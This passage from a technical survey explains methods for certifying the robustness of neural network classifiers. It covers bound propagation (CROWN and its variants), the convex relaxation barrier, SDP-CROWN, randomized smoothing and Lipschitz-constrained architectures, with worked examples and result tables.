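Bound propagation and randomized smoothing avoid the search over neuron states and the large matrix inequalities. Bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and computes a certified radius from the results. Both work on networks too large for semidefinite programs. However, the bounds from propagation can be very loose, and smoothing gives only a statistical guarantee about a modified classifier.

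### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. This takes only two additional passes through the network, according to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

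Intervals, like the crude check on the two-neuron network, combine worst cases that no single input produces, and these errors compound with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split verification across two GPUs using a scheme that relied on intervals for some of the hidden neurons. On benchmark networks with 256 neurons per layer, its bounds differed from the single-GPU bounds by less than a millionth with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four, and by up to 792 with six.

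### Linear bounds and the backward pass

A tighter method keeps each bound as a linear function of the input, so that shared inputs can cancel. Stable neurons are already linear. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the upper line is the one from the mixed-integer program, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is

h ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

This is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

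The backward pass starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer, and the pass repeats this step until only the network's inputs remain. No solver is necessary, because the maximum of a linear function over a box or a ball has a simple formula. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents this method, called CROWN, which also covers activations such as tanh and the sigmoid.

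Consider a network with two weight matrices and three hidden neurons:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2), h_3 = max(0, x_1)

score of A = h_1 + h_2 − h_3, score of B = 2.5

Both inputs range from −1 to 1. A can score at most 1, so B always wins. Interval bounds cannot prove this because they put h_1 and h_2 between 0 and 2 and h_3 between 0 and 1, which allows A to score 4.

In the backward pass, h_1 and h_2 have positive coefficients, so their upper lines apply:

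h_1 ≤ (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1 and h_2 ≤ (x_1 − x_2)/2 + 1.

The coefficient of h_3 is negative, so its lower line applies, h_3 ≥ αx_1. Substituting all three gives

score of A ≤ (1 − α)x_1 + 2.

The x_2 terms cancel, and the maximum over the box is 3 − α. With α = 0 this is 3, which is inconclusive, but with α = 1 it is 2, which completes the proof.

### Choosing the slopes

CROWN sets each slope with a quick rule that keeps the area between the lower line and the ReLU small. The slope is 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 if it extends further below. The rule considers each neuron separately and ignores how the slope affects the final bound. In the example, the input to h_3 lies between −1 and 1, so both slopes leave the same area, but only one of them lets CROWN prove the property.

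α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, tune them by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, and move any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the example, the bound falls by 1 for every unit of α, so the updates raise α until it reaches 1. Every intermediate setting is also valid, which means the procedure can stop at any time.

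The slopes also affect the ranges l and u of neurons in later layers, so tuning the slopes tightens the relaxation itself. Suppose a second hidden layer contains the neuron max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − 1). The upper limit on its input is 2 with α = 0 but only 1 with α = 1, and the smaller limit lowers the neuron's upper line.

A linear program cannot do this, because treating the ranges as variables would make the problem nonlinear. With the same fixed ranges, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could give tighter bounds than a linear program whose ranges came from untuned slopes, and could run ten to a hundred times faster.

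### The cost in passes

Once the verifier has the ranges of all the hidden neurons, one backward pass bounds the output. Finding those ranges takes another pass from each hidden layer back to the input, so the total number of layer steps grows with the square of the depth. For m = 20, it is 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210, compared with 20 for a forward pass. Each step also handles a row of coefficients for every neuron in the starting layer, so it takes roughly w times as much arithmetic as a forward step.

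α-CROWN needs T full backward passes to update its slopes T times, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). This is still little computation compared with solving a semidefinite program. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues computed certificates for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

At larger sizes, memory becomes the practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its first weight matrix takes about 4 GB, and CROWN needed 26.8 GB on one GPU to process 2,048 inputs together. Dividing the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory on each. Another scheme stores part of every weight matrix on each GPU and assembles a matrix only when the calculation reaches it. This reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and gave bounds identical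 to the last bit. With branch and bound, the slopes took more memory than the weights, and neither scheme solved that problem.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Even the best slope in the example gives a bound of 2, while the true maximum is 1. The lines allow h_1 and h_2 to both equal 1 at the input (0, 0), where their true values are 0. A linear program that uses every line at once allows the same values, so it also gives a bound of 2.

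*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this limit applies to every method that finds a range for each neuron's input and then relaxes each activation separately over that range. These methods include intervals, CROWN, the linear programs built from the same lines, and methods that work with the dual problem. One of the dual methods starts from the original network equations without relaxing them, but Salman and colleagues prove that its best possible bound is the same.

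To measure how much the best possible method in this class could achieve, they next solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then one for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure bounds the share of test images that the network misclassifies at some point within the radius.

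| Training | Radius | Lower bound from attacks | Upper bound, mixed-integer program | Upper bound, best relaxation | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the best relaxation lowered the fast method's bound by only about 10 percentage points. The mixed-integer program reached its one-hour limit on some images, so the true error may be lower than its bound. The best relaxation's bound was therefore at least 17 points too high on the ordinary network and at least 27 points too high on the adversarially trained one.

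Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations an attack could find, using ten images from each dataset. The certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller on CIFAR-10. The third row of the table shows that the barrier matters much less when training has made the relaxation tight.

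### Ways past the barrier

One way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons together. In the three-neuron example, h_1 + h_2 ≤ x_1 + 1 holds everywhere in the box. Using this constraint instead of the two separate upper lines gives a score of at most x_1 + 1 − max(0, x_1), which never exceeds 1, so the bound is exact. Choosing which neurons to group is difficult because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

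Splitting also falls outside the class, because it replaces one relaxation with several tighter ones. In the example, treating positive and negative x_1 separately lowers the bound from 2 to 5/3. Branch and bound keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds a multiplier for each split neuron, so bound propagation can account for the splits without solving a linear program for each case. Semidefinite relaxations are outside the class because their matrix links neurons in the same layer.

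Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past the barrier that still handles one neuron at a time. The usual relaxation treats a neuron's output as a function of a single number, its weighted input. Theirs treats the output as a function of all the separate values that feed the neuron. On the original two-neuron network, with both inputs between −ε and ε, this gives

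h_1 ≤ x_2 + ε and h_2 ≤ −x_2 + ε.

Adding them gives h_1 + h_2 ≤ 2ε, the true maximum. The usual lines give 3ε and the semidefinite relaxation gives 2.41ε.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have up to 5 × 10^30 inequalities of this kind, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so the verifier adds inequalities only as it needs them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a fast propagation method this way, and it certified more images than the best possible method within the barrier. The stronger inequalities do not always help. In the three-neuron example, they still allow h_1 = h_2 = 1 at (0, 0), so the bound stays at 2.

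### What a box around a ball costs

Bound propagation is particularly loose for Euclidean distance. A ball of radius r extends a distance r in each coordinate direction, so the smallest box that contains it has sides of length 2r. A corner of the box differs from the centre by r in all d coordinates, which puts it at a distance of

√(r² + … + r²) = r√d.

This is the same factor, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, that weakens a Euclidean certificate when it is converted to a box.

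CROWN uses the ball in the last step of the backward pass. Its bounds loosen earlier, when it draws lines for each ReLU over that ReLU's own range. Together these ranges form a box, so the lines must hold for combinations of values that no input in the ball produces.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, recover part of this loss. Take a layer of w neurons whose inputs z_1, …, z_w form a vector of length at most r, and suppose we want an upper bound on the sum of the neurons' outputs. Since max(0, t) = ½t + ½|t|, that sum is

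½(z_1 + … + z_w) + ½(|z_1| + … + |z_w|).

The first part is already linear. For the second, ordinary bound propagation uses |z_i| ≤ r for each neuron separately, which gives a bound of wr/2. But the inputs cannot all equal r at once. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their absolute values add up to at most r√w, which lowers the bound to r√w/2. With w = 100 and r = 1, the constant falls from 50 to 5.

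SDP-CROWN finds this constant by adding one parameter per layer, a multiplier λ for the limit on the vector's length. For any λ > 0,

½|z_i| ≤ λz_i²/2 + 1/(8λ).

Summing over the layer gives the constant λr²/2 + w/(8λ). The bound is valid for every positive λ, and the best λ gives r√w/2. The verifier tunes λ and the slopes together by gradient steps. A full semidefinite relaxation would need about w² variables for the layer.

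On the original two-neuron network, when the input lies in a ball of radius ε around (0, 0), the vector of hidden inputs has length at most √2·ε. The new bound is h_1 + h_2 ≤ x_1 + ε, which is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.4 this is 0.8, the true maximum, while the ordinary lines give 0.966. Chiu and colleagues prove that their bound is exact for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other centres and deeper networks, they rely on experiments.

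### Results on 65,000 neurons

The table shows verified accuracy on 200 images for four of their nine networks, all with Euclidean perturbations. The fourth column gives the best result from verifiers that add branch and bound or cutting planes to α-CROWN.

| Network and radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | With branching or cuts | Product bound | SDP-CROWN, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
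| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 32.5%, 2.5 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5%, 88 s |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional, 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5%, 16 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5%, 73 s |

The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, far too many for ordinary semidefinite programs. The method is faster than a full semidefinite relaxation but less precise. On the smallest network, the full relaxation verified 53% of images, close to the attack limit, but took about 18 minutes per image.

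The product bound also beat α-CROWN on every network, which is unusual. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all of the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, and SDP-CROWN benefits from this too. It needs a ball containing each layer's inputs, and on these networks it gets one by multiplying the original radius by the spectral norms of the preceding matrices.

### Affine-image SDP-CROWN

Such a ball is far too large on networks without Lipschitz regularization. Across the benchmarks in the November 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues, the product bound ranges from 0.79 to 5.13 for the regularized networks and from 325 to 1,132 for the unregularized ones.

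An ellipsoid can fit better than a ball because it can have a different width in each direction. SDP-CROWN can use ellipsoids, but only those whose axes line up with the coordinates, and a weight matrix usually tilts the axes. Suppose two neurons receive z_1 = x_1 and z_2 = x_1 + 0.1x_2, with (x_1, x_2) in a ball of radius 1. The difference z_2 − z_1 is 0.1x_2, so it never exceeds 0.1. SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid allows a difference of about 2, 20 times too large.

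Affine-image SDP-CROWN keeps the equation z = Wx + b, along with a limit on x from the previous layer. At the first layer, this describes the neurons' inputs exactly. At later layers, the only looseness comes from earlier layers. It also tunes the coefficients of the linear bound freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

Keeping the equation brings back a matrix constraint. The verifier must choose a number s for which sI − M has no negative eigenvalues, where M is a matrix built from W and the multipliers. A smaller s gives a tighter bound. Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix that meets this condition has no negative eigenvalues.

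For example, let M have the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). The smallest valid s is its largest eigenvalue, about 4.303. Diagonal dominance requires s to be at least 4 + 1 = 5 for the first row and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second, so s = 5 is valid but larger than necessary. Rescaling the coordinates changes these requirements to 4 + t and 1 + 1/t for any positive t. At t = 0.303, both equal 4.303, which matches the largest eigenvalue. For larger matrices, the bound can still be loose after rescaling. The verifier tunes the scaling factors by gradient steps along with everything else it optimizes, and convolutional layers make this easier because most entries of M are zero.

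The next table covers the five networks without Lipschitz regularization. The improvement over the best earlier method ranges from 17 to 57.5 percentage points, or from 27 to 63.5 with branch and bound.

| Network and radius | Attack limit | Best earlier method | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
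| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, second adversarially trained network, 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

Without branch and bound, the method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image. But these networks are small, with 4,804 hidden neurons for MNIST and 6,244 for CIFAR-10. Both are below the 10,000 neurons at which, according to the same paper, semidefinite relaxations become prohibitive. The experiments also applied the new constraint only to the first layer. On the regularized networks, including the one with 65,000 neurons, the improvement over SDP-CROWN was 2 to 11.5 points. The paper therefore doesn't show that the large gains carry over to large networks with ordinary training. The method currently supports only ReLU networks.

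### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns the original classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the class that f is most likely to predict for the noisy input. The method uses only the outputs of f and does not analyse its layers, so it works with any architecture and any number of parameters. Salman and colleagues say their barrier does not apply to randomized smoothing.

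Let p be the probability that f predicts the top class for a noisy copy of x. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if p is above 1/2, the prediction of g cannot change within the Euclidean radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

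The formula comes from the worst classifier consistent with p. This classifier has a flat boundary at distance R from x, with the top class on one side and a rival on the other. Moving x straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of the top class as fast as any classifier allows. The probability reaches 1/2 at the boundary, so no shorter movement can change the prediction.

At (0, 0), the original two-neuron network f predicts B, and the true radius is 0.5. With σ = 0.25, f predicts B for 97.5% of noisy inputs, so R is about 0.49. In practice p is unknown, so the verifier estimates it by sampling. If 9,754 of 10,000 samples give B, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.970, which certifies a radius of 0.47.

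| Noise σ | Probability of B | Radius if p were known | Typical radius from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9999% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 97.5% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 78.8% | 0.40 | 0.38 |

With little noise, every sample gives B, but 10,000 samples are too few to prove how close p is to 1. f makes more mistakes as the noise increases, so developers usually train it on noisy images.

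Each sample requires one run of the network, and the benefit of adding samples diminishes quickly. If the network assigns every sample to the same class, 1,000 samples certify a radius of 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence, 10,000 certify 3.20σ and 100,000 certify 3.81σ. At 1,000 runs per second, 100,000 samples take 100 seconds per image, so the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take 58 days.

The guarantee is statistical. At 99.9% confidence, each attempt to certify an image has up to one chance in a thousand of overestimating p, which may make the certified radius too large. More sampling can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

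The guarantee also applies only to g, not f, and the two can disagree. At the input (0.45, 0), the two-neuron network predicts B. With σ = 0.5, it predicts B for only 48% of noisy copies, so g predicts A. Anyone who wants the certified behaviour must therefore deploy g. Every prediction then requires many runs of the network, and the sampled answer can itself be wrong.

Smoothing has nevertheless produced certificates for ImageNet, whose images have d = 150,528 at the usual resolution. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before an existing classifier processed the image. Together, the two networks have more than 800 million parameters. If every coordinate can change at once, a radius of 0.5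 covers changes of only 0.5/√150,528 per coordinate, or about a third of one brightness level in each colour channel.

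## Networks built to be nonexpansive or contractive

All the methods so far start from a trained network and try to bound its behaviour. The alternative is to constrain the weights during training so that a useful bound holds by construction. If every layer is nonexpansive, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then so is the whole network, at any depth. The margin condition then gives a certified radius of

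(top score − best rival score) / √2

from a single forward pass. To certify a radius of 36/255, a common choice for colour images, the top score must lead by about 0.20.

Training also has to produce leads of that size, so developers usually subtract an offset of about √2·ε from the true class's score before computing the loss. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2, but the lead fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A nonexpansive network had a lead of only 0.34, which was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

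A contractive network has a Lipschitz constant strictly below 1. Feedback loops, recurrent networks and implicit networks often need this stronger property because they apply the same map repeatedly. A deep classifier gains nothing from contraction at every layer. If each of 50 layers has a constant of 0.9, the score vectors of two images differ by at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the distance between the images. Multiplying the scores by 194 undoes the shrinkage, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 194, so the certified radii stay the same. The training gradients also shrink from layer to layer.

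### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalization, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces a trainable matrix θ with W = θ/‖θ‖. Power iteration estimates the norm by multiplying a vector by θ and θᵀ in turn, which rotates it toward the direction that θ stretches most. Each training step runs one round, which takes about 2w² multiplications for a w × w layer, as many as passing two images through the layer.

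The drawback is that dividing by the norm shrinks every direction equally. In the earlier example of alternating matrices, normalization changes each matrix's stretching factors from 2 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.25. The product bound is now 1, but the two matrices together shrink everything by a factor of 4. With ten matrices the true constant is 1/1,024, so the certified radii are at least 1,024 times too small.

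### Orthogonal layers

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve length. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network at any depth. A rectangular matrix that reduces the dimension can satisfy WWᵀ = I instead. Luo and colleagues show that such a matrix preserves lengths in some directions and sends the remaining directions to zero.

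One way to obtain an orthogonal matrix is to add a penalty on WᵀW − I to the training loss, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal. Another is the Cayley transform, which turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ.

If A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so W rotates vectors by a quarter turn. Ordinary gradient descent can train θ because every value of θ gives a valid W. The linear solve takes on the order of w³ operations per training step, about as many as passing w images through the layer. After training, the developer can compute W once and store it.

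Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because using an orthogonal matrix at each filter position does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. One solution is to use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a small matrix for each frequency, then make each of those matrices orthogonal. This requires a forward and an inverse transform in every layer, even after training.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid both the transform and the reparameterization. They start with orthogonal matrices and update them by rotation:

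W ← W exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ.

The exponential of such a Δ is always orthogonal. Since training steps are small, the first few terms of its series, I + Δ + Δ²/2, are usually enough, and the update adds at most five matrix multiplications. This approximation is not exactly orthogonal. If Δ has the rows (0, −0.03) and (0.03, 0), the approximation has norm 1.0000001 instead of 1. Over 100,000 such steps the error would grow to 1%, so the method restores exact orthogonality at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data).

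LipNeXt also contains no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all lengths only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

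### The trouble with ReLU and two remedies

Orthogonal weights do not prevent losses in the activations. A ReLU erases any difference between two negative inputs. The simplest example is the absolute value, which has Lipschitz constant 1:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Both weight matrices in this network have norm √2. If each norm can be at most 1, one hidden layer of ReLUs can produce at most |x|/2, which halves the margins.

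Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proposed sorting activations in 2019. The simplest version, MinMax, takes two values and returns the larger, then the smaller. Because it only reorders its inputs, it preserves the length of the input vector. A network with MinMax can compute |x| exactly using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first matrix maps x to x/√2 and −x/√2, MinMax returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the second matrix subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2.

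Anil and colleagues proved that neural networks with sorting activations and norm-limited weights can approximate every single-output Lipschitz function. Their proof uses the ∞-norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that the proof does not transfer directly to Euclidean distance. According to Combettes and Pesquet, sorting is an averaged operator with α = 1, so their norm-sum bound θ cannot improve on the product bound. With orthogonal weights, no improvement is needed because the product bound is already 1.

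The other remedy keeps the ReLU but constrains the weights on both sides of it together. The slope inequalities in LipSDP make this possible. Alexandre Araujo and colleagues used them in 2023 to derive the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The layer is nonexpansive for every θ with no zero columns.

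To prove this, take two inputs that differ by Δx, let Δh be the resulting difference in the ReLU outputs, and write v = D⁻¹Δh. The squared distance between the layer's outputs is

‖Δx − 2θv‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4vᵀθᵀΔx + 4vᵀθᵀθv.

The slope limits give Δh_i((θᵀΔx)_i − Δh_i) ≥ 0 for every neuron. Dividing each inequality by the matching entry of D and adding them gives vᵀθᵀΔx ≥ vᵀDv. Therefore

‖Δx − 2θv‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4vᵀ(D − θᵀθ)v.

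Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is diagonally dominant and has no negative eigenvalues. The last term can therefore only lower the bound, and the outputs are never further apart than the inputs.

With one input, one neuron and no bias, the layer computes x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|, so it preserves length. Davide Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that nonexpansive ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any nonexpansive single-output function on a bounded region. SLL has such a connection. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding result for functions with several outputs.

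Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester derived the Sandwich layer from the same inequalities, also in 2023:

f(x) = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is any diagonal matrix with positive entries, and an extended Cayley transform produces A and B. Setting Ψ = I, A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 gives |x| again. The matrices on either side of the ReLU each have norm √2, so multiplying their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, while the layer's construction guarantees a bound of 1.

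These are the main operation counts for a layer with w inputs and w outputs. Passing w images through one w × w matrix takes w³ operations.

| Method | Extra work per training step | Exactly nonexpansive in exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | About 2w² per round of power iteration | Only if the norm estimate is not too low |
| Orthogonality penalty | Two or three matrix products, order w³ | No |
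| Cayley transform | A linear solve, order w³ | Yes |
| Rotation updates (LipNeXt) | Up to five matrix products, order w³ | After each correction |
| SLL | One product, θᵀθ, order w³ | Yes |
| Sandwich | An extended Cayley transform, order w³ | Yes |

### A cheaper constraint from 2025

These designs fix the form of each layer. Another approach keeps an ordinary network and penalizes its Lipschitz bound during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) proposes two such methods. One of them, Lip-Loop, alternates between gradient training and solving a semidefinite program for the whole network, so its computing time grows with the cube of n, the number of hidden neurons.

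The paper's scalable method, RS-LMI, requires τI − WᵀW to have no negative eigenvalues for each layer separately. The smallest valid τ is ‖W‖², so multiplying the square roots of these τ values across layers gives the product bound. In the example of two alternating matrices, LipSDP gives 1 and the product bound is 4, so RS-LMI is not equivalent to LipSDP, although the paper presents it that way.

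RS-LMI reduces the computation further by checking the condition on only r random directions, with r much smaller than w. This takes wr² + r³ operations per layer, according to ul Abdeen and colleagues. Multiplying the weight matrix by the random directions takes another w²r, which is still far less than w³.

A random subspace can miss most of the direction that W stretches most. Suppose w = 1,000, r = 50 and τ = 1, and W stretches a single direction by 3 and sends all others to zero. A random 50-dimensional subspace contains about 5% of that direction's squared length, so the largest squared stretch within it is about 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The matrix passes the check even though its norm is three times the limit. The sketch can guide training, but certifying the network afterwards requires computing the full norm of every matrix.

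On MNIST, RS-LMI reached 97.8% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 10.3, compared with 96.5% and 140.6 for ordinary training. On ImageNet, it trained a ResNet-18 to 63% accuracy in 5.4 GB of memory, but the bound was 65,464. With a bound that large, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require the top score to exceed the second by about 13,000. The paper reports no verified accuracy.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

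The nonexpansive designs produce usable certificates on both datasets. The next table gives Hu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. For the last two rows, the training data also included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Verified at 36/255 | Verified at 72/255 | Verified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
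| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Even the smallest of these networks has 68 million parameters, compared with 2.47 million for the large CIFAR-10 network in the SDP-CROWN tests.

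Adding data helped more than adding parameters at the larger radii. Without generated images, a still larger LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but lower verified accuracy, because it overfitted the 50,000 training images. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of verified accuracy.

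On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Trained for 36/255: clean, verified | Trained for 1: clean, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | Not reported |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
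| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Size is no longer the obstacle, since the 2-billion-parameter network took about 18 minutes per epoch, normalized to one machine with eight H100 GPUs. But at radius 36/255, its verified accuracy was only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of a BRONet that had 4% as many parameters and was trained with extra images. At radius 1, it beat the older LiResNet by 8.2 points.

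Randomized smoothing still does much better on this dataset. It certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, a larger share than LipNeXt classifies correctly without any perturbation. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its guarantee is not statistical.

### Transformers and self-attention

LipNeXt borrows parts of its layout from transformers but leaves out self-attention, their central component. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on the dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded.

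To see why, suppose three one-dimensional tokens have values 0, r and −r, and each is weighted in proportion to the exponential of its product with the first token. The weights are then all 1/3, and the weighted average is 0. Moving the first token slightly above 0 shifts weight from −r to r, and the average changes (1 + 2r²)/3 times as fast as the token. This rate is 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every input.

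Limiting the size of the tokens makes the Lipschitz constant of self-attention finite. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré prove an upper bound on this constant that grows with √N for sequences of N tokens within a fixed bounded set. Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance. The 2026 paper *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* builds Lipschitz layers from gradient flows and studies which functions these networks can approximate.

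Large transformers have not yet combined a small Lipschitz bound with good accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴, though the model's true sensitivity is probably far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, this model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

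*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues) keeps ordinary attention in vision transformers and certifies individual images with local bounds. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) uses a vision transformer built on shifts. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

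### Objections to certification by design

The most obvious drawback of these networks is their lower accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80%, while the best LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, or 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Larger networks and more data have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is now 92.7%. Larger networks seem to help less on ImageNet, where doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only about one point.

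Another objection is that these designs don't help with networks already in use. *CertViT*, a 2023 method, starts from a pre-trained vision transformer and alternates between lowering its Lipschitz bound and projecting the weights to preserve its accuracy. This avoids training from scratch, but the certificate applies to the modified network, so a guarantee for the original weights still requires a verifier.

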